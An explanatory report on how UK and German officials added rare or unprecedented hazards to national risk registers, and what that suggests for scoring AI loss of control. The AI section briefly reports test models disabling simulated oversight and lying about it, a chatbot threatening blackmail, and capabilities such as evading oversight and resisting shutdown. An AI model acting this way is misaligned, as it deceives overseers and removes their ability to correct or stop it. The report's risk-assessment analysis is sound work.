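# How hazards with little or no record entered national risk registers, and what this suggests for AI loss of control

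## What a national risk register is and how a hazard qualifies

A national risk register is a government's official list of the most serious emergencies the country could face, with estimates of how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Officials use the list to decide what to plan, train and stockpile for. The United Kingdom first published one in 2008. Its current edition includes terrorist attacks, floods, power cuts, animal disease and severe space weather, meaning eruptions on the Sun that can disrupt electricity grids and satellites.

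Most entries in a national risk register describe events that have happened often enough to be counted. But officials have also added a few hazards that had struck rarely, or never under modern conditions, and the evidence for these looked thin compared with the evidence for river floods. AI loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it, has no record. Whether such a hazard could be added depends first on how officials compile the register.

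### The classified assessment and the public register

Britain has a classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), which central government and local emergency planners use, and a public version called the National Risk Register (NRR). The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) came out on 16 January 2025, and the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) followed on 14 July 2026. Both editions are for people who prepare for emergencies as part of their work in businesses, voluntary organisations and public services. Households get separate advice on a government website.

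The public register leaves out some of the classified assessment. For the 2025 edition, officials merged the most sensitive risks into themed groups and plotted each group at the average of its members' scores. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) acknowledges that some highly sensitive areas do not appear individually, or do not appear at all. A hazard missing from the public register may therefore still be in the classified assessment, and outsiders cannot check whether it is.

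The COBR Directorate, a part of the Cabinet Office named after the briefing rooms where ministers meet in a crisis, runs the system but leaves most assessments to individual departments. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) sets out that each hazard has a lead department, which scores the risk and is then responsible for planning, response and recovery.

### From proposal to publication

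The published editions contain little about how new risks enter the register. An older internal guide from the UK government (2024), which the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry released as evidence, contains much more. The guide predates several reforms of the method, so its exact thresholds may have changed.

Under that guide, a department or agency must propose the risk, though scientists, companies and campaigners can supply the argument. The department writes a rationale that cites original sources. The reasons might include lessons from an emergency or exercise, new research or data, or a change that has made the country more vulnerable. Emergencies clearly influence these proposals. In 2026 the UK government added an entry for "digital resilience failure" that drew on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, and another for a cyber attack on water infrastructure after reports of attacks on that sector.

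A cross-government steering group then considers the proposal. Its members ask whether the scenario would have consequences that no existing entry covers, whether it is much more likely than entries with similar consequences, and where it would fall among the other entries. They ask these questions because the NSRA is a sample of the risks the country faces, which planners use to identify consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services. A hazard with a new cause but familiar consequences therefore adds little to the sample.

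A candidate risk must also meet three thresholds. It must be either a civil emergency as defined in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the law behind British emergency planning, or a serious threat to national security. Its impact must be considerable. There must also be evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that it will happen in the next year or, for an attack, credible evidence that somebody intends it and could carry it out, and that the country is vulnerable to it.

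Proposals that fall short go into a holding category, "risks under review". This can happen because the harm is too small, the likelihood too low, the description too specific or another entry too similar, or because officials do not have enough evidence to assess the proposal. A lack of evidence about a hazard therefore keeps it off the register as effectively as good evidence that it is improbable.

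The test was worded differently for the 2015 edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, when officials asked experts for events "reasonably likely to happen" within five years. Taken literally, that phrase would have excluded most rare hazards.

A proposal that passes screening needs a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the hazard after officials have set aside highly unlikely variations. It is a planning tool, not a forecast. The 2026 scenario for river flooding is a two-week flood in a large urban area that knocks out services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. In the pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill. The scores apply to the scenario rather than the hazard in general, so they depend a good deal on how the scenario is drafted. A harsher scenario would usually do more harm but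 be less likely.

The department then scores the scenario for likelihood and impact. Likelihood is the chance that the scenario occurs at least once within five years, or within two years for malicious acts, on the reasoning that malicious threats change faster. Departments use data, modelling and expert analysis to estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards. For malicious acts, they assess the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, then convert the result into a percentage so that all risks can be compared on the same scale.

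The 2025 and 2026 editions both divide impact into seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour (including public outrage), essential services, the economy, the environment, security, and international relations and order. Departments score each dimension from 0 to 5, and these scores combine into one overall figure. The scores mainly reflect harm within the UK, even when the event happens abroad. The likelihood bands below are the same in both editions, and the figures for deaths and cost are example impact indicators from the 2025 edition.

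| Score | Likelihood within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | above 25% | more than 1,000 | tens of billions |

The scales are adequate for comparing a rail crash with a heatwave but rather poor for telling one catastrophe from another. On deaths alone, a disaster that kills 1,500 people scores 5, the same as one that kills 15 million. Every scenario with a likelihood below one in 500 gets the same likelihood score of 1.

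Panels of specialists from government, industry, charities and universities review the department's work, and since the recent reforms each panel has had an independent chair. They look for gaps, doubtful assumptions and inconsistent scores. Officials also give each score a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence and the assumptions behind the analysis. Each risk's page plots the risk as a dot, with lines extending from it to show the uncertainty. The format can therefore accommodate a poorly understood hazard, provided officials have scored it.

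Each risk is a dot on the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. In the 2026 edition, for example, a pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Under the older guide, a risk in the red corner is likely to need its own plan, while general-purpose plans cover most of the rest. The lead department, which has been responsible for the risk since the assessment began, must ensure that suitable arrangements exist.

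In the last step, officials remove or merge whatever they consider too sensitive, then publish the register. The 2025 edition has 89 risks, and the 2026 edition has 95, eight of which are linked scenarios. Officials now reassess risks on a rolling basis, so they can assess a new hazard without waiting for the next full round.

### Acute and chronic risks

The process above is for acute risks, which are discrete events that call for an emergency response. Chronic risks are long-running challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or the way people live. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis*, published on 8 July 2025, covers these separately. Its 26 entries include climate change, antimicrobial resistance (microbes' ability to survive the drugs used against them) and the effects of artificial intelligence.

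The UK government thought that scores for probability and impact work less well for chronic risks, which are spread through a whole system and have no clear end. For each of these risks, it instead reviewed the literature, held workshops on how the risk might develop and mapped which risks feed into which others. Chronic risks lead to changes in policy or strategy rather than the emergency plans made for acute risks. The two kinds of risk also interact. For example, resistant bacteria would make a pandemic deadlier. Departments now have to show how chronic risks affect the acute risks they are responsible for.

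### Scoring a hazard that has not happened

A department can estimate the likelihood of a flood by counting past floods and adjusting for climate and defences. A hazard that has not occurred in the period on record has a count of zero, but that is much weaker evidence of a low likelihood than it seems.

When an event has not happened in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, according to *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995). A surgeon who has done a new operation 100 times without a death may want to report a mortality of zero, but the upper limit is about 3%.

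The same arithmetic works for years. Suppose a hazard has not struck in 100 years, and suppose its probability p is the same every year and each year is independent of the others. The chance of a clean century is then (1 − p)^100. If p is tiny, a clean century is what one would expect. As p grows, a clean century becomes a stroke of luck, and the upper bound is the value of p at which that luck has only a 5% chance:

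(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.03.

After a century without an event, the yearly probability could still be as high as about 3%. Over the register's five-year period that becomes 1 − (1 − 0.03)^5, or about 14%. This falls in the 5–25% band, which has a likelihood score of 4, the same score the government gives a pandemic. The record is also consistent with a score of 1, 2 or 3, so it excludes only the top band.

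A longer clean record lowers the five-year upper bound only slowly. On the same assumptions, it takes about 290 clean years to bring it under 5%, about 1,500 to bring it under 1% and about 7,500 to bring it under 0.2%. Showing from the record alone that a hazard falls below the older guide's threshold of 1 in 100,000 would take some 300,000 clean years. No clean record of practical length can settle whether a candidate meets the threshold, so a great deal depends on who has the burden of proof. The guide puts it on whoever wants the hazard included.

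The 14% is an upper bound, so it would be a mistake to enter it on the matrix as the likelihood. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives a medical example. A new contrast agent for X-rays has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients, so the rule of three puts the upper bound at 1.8%. But doctors know that the old agent causes a reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and they have reason to expect something similar from the new one. Including that knowledge in the calculation as a starting assumption (a "prior", in statistics) lowers the upper bound to 0.11%.

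When a hazard has not yet occurred, its estimated probability depends heavily on the starting assumption, and Winkler and colleagues show that assumptions statisticians regard as neutral can lead to very different answers. In the earlier example of a hazard with no events in 100 years, treating every yearly probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible beforehand gives about a 4.7% chance of an event in the next five years. The Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice, gives about 2.4%, and others push the estimate towards zero. An official who scores such a hazard is therefore mostly reporting what experts believed before they looked at the record. That may be reasonable, since experts often know a lot about a hazard's causes, but the confidence rating should reflect that the score relies on judgement.

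These calculations all assume that the yearly probability stays constant, which is wrong when the hazard is changing. If a technology is spreading or becoming more powerful, the quiet years before it existed, or while it was weak, are almost no evidence about the next five. If only the last ten of the 100 years resemble present conditions, the five-year upper bound rises from 14% to 78%. With three such years it is over 99%, so the record rules out almost nothing. The record can also overstate the present danger, for example when defences have improved.

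### Three ways for a record to be thin

Some hazards, such as large volcanic eruptions and severe pandemics, recur at intervals longer than a career in government and sometimes longer than a lifetime. Researchers can gather more data on them by going further back, through archives and geological deposits, or by looking at more countries. If the underlying rate has been fairly steady, the arithmetic above then becomes useful because n is large. The remaining task is to persuade officials that a hazard outside living memory belongs in a five-year plan.

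Other hazards have long existed but have new consequences because technology has changed what they can damage. The Sun produced violent storms long before anyone depended on satellites. Records of past storms therefore help analysts estimate likelihood but are much less useful for estimating impact, which analysts have to work out from engineering models and smaller incidents. In its 2026 guide, the UK government similarly describes disruption to space services, including by severe space weather, as a greater threat because the country relies more on infrastructure in orbit.

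Other hazards have not yet been seen in any form that would count, so there is no past rate to extend and no damage to scale up. The case has to rest on a mechanism: what conditions would have to hold, how close the world is to each, and whether partial versions have appeared. "Disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a future pandemic from an unknown pathogen, differs from these hazards because pandemics as a class are familiar, which is why officials can give the scenario a likelihood of 5–25%. AI loss of control has no such class of past events.

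### What AI loss of control means

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. General-purpose systems, such as chatbots and the agents built on the same models, can do many kinds of task.

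The second half of the definition is hard to meet. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail and ruin them. The experts class this as misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers or users intended, but it was not loss of control because people could still correct the system or switch it off.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control would require three conditions at once. AI systems would need sufficient capabilities, including the ability to evade oversight, carry out long plans and keep running when people try to stop them. They would also need a propensity to use those capabilities against human control, either because somebody directed them to or because they were misaligned. Finally, people would have to deploy them in a setting that gave them the opportunity, which depends on how critical the surrounding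 systems are and what the AI can access and has permission to do. For example, a system that can rent cloud computers has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

This gives an assessor something to examine in place of a frequency, but it does not yet provide a number. Some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report judged in February 2026 that systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low to enable loss of control. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. The report also found a shortage of detailed threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how such an event might unfold. A department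 would need roughly this kind of account to write a reasonable worst-case scenario.

More recent work has focused on warning signs. In August 2026, AI safety researchers suggested in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that tests for self-replication and resistance to shutdown can make the assessment more concrete. They treat the results as evidence about component capabilities, not as proof that current systems could cause full loss of control.

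The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, and separates it from the passive form, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they lose control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the same term for both. A British official would have to distinguish them. An AI system that escaped its operators and resisted shutdown over a few days would look like an acute risk, for which officials could write a scenario and plan a response, while a slow drift into dependence fits the definition of a chronic risk.

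## Pandemic influenza and new diseases, 2003–2019

The British government's first *National Risk Register*, published by the Cabinet Office on 8 August 2008, gave an influenza pandemic the highest impact of any hazard. The last one had come 40 years earlier, and the virus that would cause the next did not yet exist. Officials intended the register to make people more aware of the risks the country faced and to encourage them to think about how prepared they were.

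CIDRAP's *Britain ranks flu pandemic among top threats* (2008), a news article from an American infectious-disease research centre, reports that officials rated the impact of pandemic influenza far above that of terrorist attacks, coastal flooding and industrial accidents on the register's risk matrix. They thought it only slightly less likely than severe weather, but gave no numerical probability for any of these risks.

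According to a footnote to the matrix, in the copy that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published as evidence, officials left out a terrorist attack with a nuclear device, which had no historical precedent. Strictly speaking, the next pandemic virus had no precedent either, but officials could treat it as another event of a known kind, which made it much easier to list.

### Three pandemics and two warnings

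The family of comparable events was the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968. Three events in a hundred years suggest a yearly probability of about 3%, or roughly 14% over the register's five-year period. This central estimate is the same as the upper limit for a hazard with no events in a century. Because three events are so few, the 95% confidence interval for the five-year probability is wide, from about 3% to 35%. The likelihood score on the current British scale could therefore be 3, 4 or 5.

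The record is much less useful for estimating severity. The 1918 pandemic probably killed more than 50 million people worldwide, and those of 1957 and 1968 killed far fewer. Estimates of the worst plausible case therefore have to rely heavily on a single event, which happened before doctors had antibiotics or intensive care.

This history had led the World Health Organization (WHO) to plan for a pandemic well before the British register existed. Hall and Scheuermann, in *Die Krise des Szenarios*, describe how WHO came to fear that an influenza virus could cause a pandemic as devastating as that of 1918–20. It drew up its first pandemic plan, and in 1999 it recommended that member states start planning for influenza themselves, which many did.

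Two outbreaks then made the danger look more immediate. SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), a new disease caused by a coronavirus, emerged in Asia in November 2002. It infected about 8,100 people and killed 774 of them before health services contained it. The German federal government's *Bericht zur Risikoanalyse im Bevölkerungsschutz 2012* (2013), a report on risks to the civilian population, describes how the disease spread. A doctor staying at a hotel in Hong Kong infected at least 13 other guests and visitors, and they spread the virus to 27 countries very quickly. One hotel guest was the source of 225 infections in Toronto, where the health department put more than 23,000 people in quarantine.

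The other warning was H5N1, a bird flu virus that appeared in south-east Asia in 1996. By 2015, according to the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2*, it had killed millions of poultry and several hundred people. H5N1 did not pass easily between people, but it could start a pandemic if it gained that ability. German officials linked their country's influenza planning specifically to the rise in human cases of H5N1, and the national plan they cited dates from 2007.

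Most of the people who pressed the case in Britain already worked for or advised the government. In 2003 the government set up the National Expert Panel on New and Emerging Infections (NEPNEI), whose independent members advised England's Chief Medical Officer on subjects including pandemic influenza, West Nile virus and drug-resistant tuberculosis. The Department of Health was the lead department for new diseases, and a scientific advisory body on pandemic influenza recommended the death toll used in the classified assessment. When a hazard has this much support in a ministry, a department can propose it without an outside campaign.

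### How officials reached 750,000 deaths

Each hazard in the classified assessment had its own sheet of a few pages. On an influenza sheet released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials based the reasonable worst-case scenario on experience of the 20th-century pandemics and mathematical analysis of them. Up to 50% of the population has symptoms during one or more waves lasting 15 weeks, and up to 2.5% of those people die. For a population of 60 million, roughly that of the UK in 2008, this gives:

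60,000,000 × 0.50 = 30,000,000 people ill

30,000,000 × 0.025 = 750,000 deaths

In the same sheet, up to 4% of the sick need hospital care, and a quarter of those patients need the highest level of critical care. That comes to as many as 1.2 million hospital patients, 300,000 of them in critical care.

Most of the uncertainty in the death toll comes from the fatality rate. Earlier pandemics killed between about 0.2% and 2% of the people who fell ill, which would mean 60,000 to 600,000 deaths if half the population fell ill. The planners' rate of 2.5% was slightly above the worst of these. The government's National Security Strategy of March 2008 gave a similar range, 50,000 to 750,000 deaths, according to an article of the same name in the pacifist newspaper *Peace News*. Government guidance quoted by the campaign group Humane Being has a lower minimum of 20,000 but the same maximum of 750,000,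 the figure most press reports used.

Officials knew that 750,000 was an extreme figure. They warned on the sheet that combining the two percentages could mislead, because a pandemic was relatively unlikely to have both the highest illness rate and the highest death rate. On another sheet from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), they asked local planners to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths, perhaps half of them within three weeks at the peak. If half the population fell ill, this would mean a fatality rate of about 0.7% to 1% among the ill. Anything worse would require help from central government.

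The scenario wasn't an upper limit either. In a version of the sheet that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) released, officials wrote that they knew of no link between how easily an influenza virus spreads and how severe an illness it causes. A new virus could therefore spread easily and cause severe illness, and pandemics "significantly more serious" than the scenario were possible.

Officials left the effect of countermeasures out of the scenario's 750,000 deaths because nobody could predict how well they would work against an unknown virus. That was defensible for comparing a pandemic with a flood, but it made the scenario more useful for planning how to cope with a very large number of deaths than for deciding which measures might prevent them.

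The H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009 was much milder than the scenario. Officials still kept pandemic influenza as the highest risk in the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* (2010). This was reasonable, because one mild pandemic is weak evidence about the severity of the next, and the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had already shown that most are much milder than the one in 1918. In November 2011 the Department of Health (2011) replaced its national framework for an influenza pandemic with a strategy that drew on the lessons of 2009. The strategy was meant to help public and private organisations, including pharmacists and dentists, write their own response plans.

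### The separate entry for new diseases

A second entry in the register, with much smaller numbers, covered "emerging infectious diseases", meaning infections that are new or newly recognised in people. StrategicRISK, a trade magazine, reported in 2008 that, according to the register, there had been 30 of these worldwide in the previous 25 years. Officials thought a new one was unlikely to spread to the UK.

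The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released a sheet for this entry that dates from August 2014 or later. The scenario is roughly the SARS outbreak set in Britain. Travellers bring the infection home and pass it to family and close contacts, and it then spreads to staff in a hospital. There are up to 2,000 casualties and up to 200 deaths, since about 10% of SARS patients had died. Local intensive care units face short-term disruption, and hospitals may have to postpone planned operations for several weeks. The Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, a group of outside experts, endorsed these figures.

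Officials also used SARS to estimate the likelihood. They reasoned that new infections that jump from animals to people are common, but very few can spread between people as SARS did. SARS had not returned since health services contained it, apart from a few laboratory infections, and H5N1 had shown no sign of spreading easily between people. They put the likelihood at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 20 over five years.

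Part of this reasoning was probably written several years before the edition in which it appears, and later editors seem to have kept it. The text describes H5N1 as having gone four years without spreading easily among people, but it also cites work from 2014, long after the virus had emerged.

They used much the same method for other kinds of new disease. For a food-borne infection, they took a German outbreak of *E. coli* in 2011, which had caused around 4,000 cases and 50 deaths, and adjusted it for the British population to get about 3,000 cases and 40 deaths. The adjustment is sensible if the next outbreak resembles the last one, but it allows for a change in the number of people exposed, not in the pathogen.

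MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome) then seemed to confirm the picture, because it was another coronavirus disease that killed a large share of its patients without spreading widely. The virus was discovered in 2012. By late November that year doctors had found it in six patients, two of whom had died, and German officials judged that it passed between people very poorly or not at all. UK officials mentioned MERS alongside SARS as a respiratory infection in a further edition of the emerging-disease sheet (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024). The copy of that edition in UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) has a likelihood score of 4, up from 3, and an unchanged impact score of 3. Officials had become more confident that a new disease would come, but they did not expect it to be any bigger.

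The UK risk register said that a new infection might not be respiratory and could reach the UK before anyone identified it. But it used different comparisons for its two entries. The influenza entry was based on past pandemics, which by definition had spread around the world. The entry for new diseases was based on recent outbreaks, and hospitals and health authorities had contained the most relevant of those. A broader category, such as pandemics of any respiratory virus, would have combined the high likelihood of a new infection with the possibility that one would spread like influenza.

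The way officials select entries may also have kept the outbreak in the new-disease entry small. They want each entry to add something new to the sample, and a new disease that overwhelmed hospitals and killed hundreds of thousands would have looked much like the influenza entry, while a small outbreak had different consequences. But readers could easily mistake the sample for a forecast and conclude that a new coronavirus would cause a few hundred deaths.

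### Germany's invented virus

In 2012 German officials also started from the SARS outbreak but reached a very different result. Federal law requires the government to work with the states (the *Länder*), which are responsible for most disaster protection, to analyse risks to the civilian population. A steering committee of ministries chose two subjects that year, a flood and an "extraordinary epidemic". The Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health agency, led the epidemic analysis and invented a virus for it called Modi-SARS.

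Modi-SARS is almost identical to the SARS virus. It comes from wild animals in south-east Asia, causes fever, a dry cough and breathing difficulties, and kills about 10% of the people who fall ill. The only change the designers made to how it spreads is that people are highly infectious as soon as their first symptoms appear, so isolation often comes too late. People with SARS became infectious only once they were clearly ill, which allowed hospitals to isolate many of them before they infected others.

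The institute used a standard epidemic model, which divides a population into those who can catch the disease, those who have it and those who have recovered. In the scenario, ten infected travellers bring the virus to a country of 80 million in which nobody is immune. Each infected person infects three others on average, or 1.6 while countermeasures such as quarantine and school closures are working. This difference compounds with each round of transmission. If immunity is ignored, the first ten cases lead to about 590,000 new cases in the tenth round at three infections per person, but only about 1,100 at 1.6.

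The designers also assumed that no vaccine would be available for three years and that the virus would mutate enough for people to catch it again after about a year. This produces three waves, in which 29 million, 23 million and 26 million people fall ill, some more than once, and at least 7.5 million die overall.

Unlike the British influenza scenario, the German one included the effects of countermeasures, which work from day 48 to day 408. With them, the first wave peaks after about 300 days with 6 million people ill at once, rather than after about 170 days with 19 million ill. According to the German analysis, the extra time could be used to make and distribute protective equipment, but medical care would still collapse nationwide, since more than 4 million people would need hospital treatment in a country with 500,000 hospital beds. The analysis also predicted shortages of masks and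 disinfectant, and warned that no guidelines existed for choosing which patients to treat when so many were infected.

They classed the pandemic as an event that happens once in 100 to 1,000 years. This is a probability of about 0.5% to 5% over five years, the same range that British officials had given their outbreak with 200 deaths.

| Scenario | Modelled on | People ill | Deaths | Likelihood over five years |
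|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK pandemic influenza | 20th-century influenza pandemics | 30 million | 750,000 | no figure in the 2008 register |
| UK emerging disease | SARS | 2,000 | 200 | 0.5–5% |
| German Modi-SARS | SARS, but infectious from the first symptoms | 78 million over three waves | at least 7.5 million | about 0.5–5% |

Adjusted to Britain's population, the German toll would be about 5.6 million, some 28,000 times the British toll for a new disease. The change in infectiousness explains only part of this difference, since the three years without a vaccine and the loss of immunity also matter a great deal. One could fairly object that a 10% fatality rate combined with near-universal infection goes beyond a *reasonable* worst case. The model was also crude. It treated all ages alike, even though SARS was far deadlier for old people, and it left out the unusually infectious patients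 who had caused most of the cases in Hong Kong and Singapore.

The identical likelihoods are still hard to defend, because an outbreak that hospitals contain should be much more likely than one that infects nearly everybody. Neither group had a frequency to work from, since nobody had seen a SARS-like virus cause a pandemic, and the German group wrote that a specific forecast of new diseases was impossible. The two ranges are best understood as rough expert judgements. The size of the disaster in each scenario depended mainly on how far the group let its virus differ from SARS.

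The German analysis had little traceable effect. The federal government sent it to parliament, where the interior committee put it on the agenda three times in 2013 and dealt with it on 17 June. When members of the Left party asked in 2020 what had happened next, the government replied in July that it knew of no follow-up evaluation by the states, which were responsible for pandemic precautions in the health sector. Federal ministries had contributed to a new national pandemic plan in 2017. The government also argued that Modi-SARS differed substantially from the virus that causes Covid-19, and that the analysis had never been a list of measures to take.

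This last point follows from how Germany had organised the work. Experts analyse risks, and a separate political process is then supposed to decide which are acceptable and what to do about the others. The Robert Koch Institute was in charge of the analysis, but no single body was responsible for acting on it. In Britain, the Department of Health did have to plan for a new disease, but its scenario was one that hospitals could handle by postponing operations.

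### A placeholder for an unknown pathogen

Pandemic influenza got onto the British register easily because there had been past pandemics, which also influenced what officials prepared for. Much of the influenza planning, such as arrangements for absent staff and excess deaths, would have been useful in any pandemic, but other parts depended on the disease. Hall and Scheuermann argue that planning around an influenza scenario had limited Germany's local health offices to a mainly coordinating role, and that Covid-19 presented them with a different problem. The UK's Covid-19 Inquiry later concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

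In 2018 WHO tried a different approach with the list of priority diseases it had kept since December 2015. The list is part of its R&D Blueprint, a programme to shorten the time between the declaration of a health emergency and the arrival of tests, vaccines and treatments. To qualify, a disease must be able to cause such an emergency and must lack effective drugs or vaccines. Experts choose candidates through rounds of questionnaires, then score them against several criteria.

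The experts met in Geneva on 6 and 7 February for the second review of the list, which WHO published as *2018 Annual review of diseases prioritized under the Research and Development Blueprint* (2018). The new list, reproduced by the disaster risk website PreventionWeb, contains Ebola, Lassa fever, Nipah, Zika and several other known diseases. MERS and SARS share an entry, so 15 years after the SARS outbreak, WHO's advisers still thought that coronaviruses could cause an emergency. The last entry is Disease X, which stands for the knowledge that a pathogen "currently unknown to cause human disease" could cause a serious international epidemic.

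Disease X stands for an unknown pathogen, so it has no specified symptoms, fatality rate or route of transmission. Scientists can still work on methods that would help against many pathogens, and WHO included Disease X explicitly to encourage this kind of work. But a health department deciding how many masks to buy needs to know roughly how many people will fall ill and how the disease spreads. To put an unknown pathogen on a risk matrix, officials would first have to invent some of its properties, as the Robert Koch Institute did with Modi-SARS.

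## Volcanic ash, 2010–2012, a known hazard missing from the list

In April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull sent a cloud of fine ash over northern Europe, and national authorities closed the affected airspace. The British government had made almost no preparations. Unlike Disease X, Icelandic ash was a danger geologists had known about for years, but it was missing from the National Risk Assessment, the classified list on which the public register is based.

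The eruption was fairly small. In the 2013 edition of its register, the UK government explained that it was so disruptive because it coincided with north-westerly winds and high pressure, which together can keep ash over Britain for long periods. Airspace over much of the UK and northern Europe was closed for six days. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers (2010) counted more than 100,000 grounded flights and five million stranded travellers during April and May, and put the cost to the European economy at €1.5–2.5 billion. The University of Reading (2013) gives a similar number of flights but says more than ten million people were directly affected.

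Volcanic ash can build up inside a jet engine and stop it. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through an ash cloud over Indonesia and lost power in all four engines. It descended more than 24,000 feet before the deposits cooled, cracked and broke off, which allowed the crew to restart the engines.

In 2010 the only guidance for pilots was still to avoid visible ash. According to the Labour MP Andrew Miller, whose speech appears in Parallel Parliament's *Scientific Advice (Emergencies) Debate* (2011), airspace stayed closed while engineers worked out what concentration was safe. Airlines could therefore do little to show that a particular flight was acceptable, and the whole industry had to wait for a safety limit that could have been worked out beforehand.

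### What scientists already knew

Iceland has about 30 volcanic systems and, on average, an eruption every five years. If eruptions happen independently at that rate, the chance of at least one in the register's five-year period is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. Large amounts of ash reach Britain only when the eruption is of the right kind and the weather is unfavourable, so serious disruption is less likely than an eruption. When officials eventually scored the ash risk, they put its likelihood between 1 in 20 and 1 in 2 over five years, the same band as pandemic influenza.

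Scientists had not predicted everything about the 2010 ash cloud, but they already knew enough to justify including volcanic ash in the national risk register. Sue Loughlin, the head of volcanology at the British Geological Survey, told MPs that the incident "wasn't particularly a surprise" to volcanologists, in evidence quoted by Parallel Parliament. The British Geophysical Association (BGA, 2010) wrote that the ash was unusually fine by the standard of modern observations. It wanted future risk assessments to include fine ash because other volcanoes, in Iceland and elsewhere, also erupt from beneath ice caps.

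### How aviation disruption left the assessment

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee investigated the episode as one of four case studies on scientific advice in emergencies. According to UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011), officials had dropped the risk of a natural disaster disrupting aviation from the assessment process in 2009, despite warnings from earth scientists. The committee believed that the government would have coped better if it had listened to the scientists, and put the cost to the British economy at hundreds of millions of pounds.

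Officials dropped an entry that covered more than volcanic ash, so its removal does not prove that anyone examined the evidence on ash and rejected it. The reason for the decision is also unclear. Miller, who chaired the committee, told the Commons in September 2011 that he had not found anyone who would admit responsibility. He said he would have expected the Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates British aviation, to bring together the scientific information and advise the Cabinet Office.

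Lord Adonis, the transport secretary during the crisis, had also referred the committee to the regulator when its members asked why Britain was so unprepared. According to SASIG (2010), a group of local authorities concerned with aviation, he added that Europe's concentrated flight paths made ash a greater risk there than elsewhere. Assessing the risk required both geologists' knowledge of the volcanoes and aviation officials' knowledge of the traffic.

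The committee put much of the blame on how the government used science. John Beddington, the government's chief scientific adviser, had not been directly involved in the National Risk Assessment. This is a good explanation of why nobody corrected the omission, but not of why someone removed the entry. According to the news report *Emergency plans 'need scientists'*, Beddington said of volcanic ash, "We should have had that on the risk register."

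The committee recommended that officials not complete the assessment until the chief scientific adviser was satisfied with how it treated scientific risks. It also wanted an independent scientific committee to review the assessment, because Parliament and the public could not read it. The government replied in May 2011 (UK Parliament, *Government response*, 2011). It agreed to give the chief scientific adviser a more formal role, and in June it told the MPs it would set up a scientific committee. Miller described this as a partial success.

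That May, another Icelandic eruption briefly disrupted flights in Scotland and northern England. Miller credited the regulator with having more specific guidance ready. The ash and weather were different from the first eruption, so this was not a controlled test of the new arrangements. The second eruption came before the new edition of the public register, so aviation officials had evidently begun to fix the problem before the hazard had a published entry.

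### A second volcano, from 1783

The Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Main Changes to the National Risk Register* (2012) lists two volcanic hazards that were new in the 2012 edition. One is an explosive eruption that emits mainly ash, like the one in 2010. The other is an effusive eruption, in which runny magma reaches the surface and releases its gas without building up much pressure. Such an eruption can emit large volumes of gas for months or years.

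Officials considered the gas-rich eruption slightly less likely than the ash-rich one but potentially much worse, because it could affect health and farming as well as transport. They made it one of the highest-priority risks in the register, alongside pandemic influenza and coastal flooding, although the last such eruption had happened more than two centuries earlier. They gave a lower priority to the ash-rich type, which had just closed Europe's airports.

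The model for the gas-rich scenario was the Laki eruption of 1783–84, when lava and gas erupted from a 27-kilometre line of fissures in Iceland. The UK government called it the best understood large eruption of this type. Laki released sulphur dioxide, chlorine and fluorine over several months, and the pollution was visible across Britain and northern Europe. At least 20% of Iceland's population died of famine and disease. Deaths in England in the summer of 1783 were 10–20% above average, and there are similar accounts from France, the Netherlands, Italy and Sweden.

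These records show that an Icelandic eruption could harm people in Britain, but they are a poor guide to how many it would kill now. The eruption may not have caused all the extra deaths recorded at the time. Britain's population is also larger and older than in 1783, has better medical care, and depends less on the local harvest.

In 2011 the atmospheric scientist Anja Schmidt and colleagues estimated that a similar eruption would cause about 140,000 additional deaths in modern Europe. They modelled how its sulphur would spread as fine particles, then estimated how many people would die from breathing them. Because the figure is for Europe, it is not directly comparable with the 750,000 British deaths in the influenza scenario.

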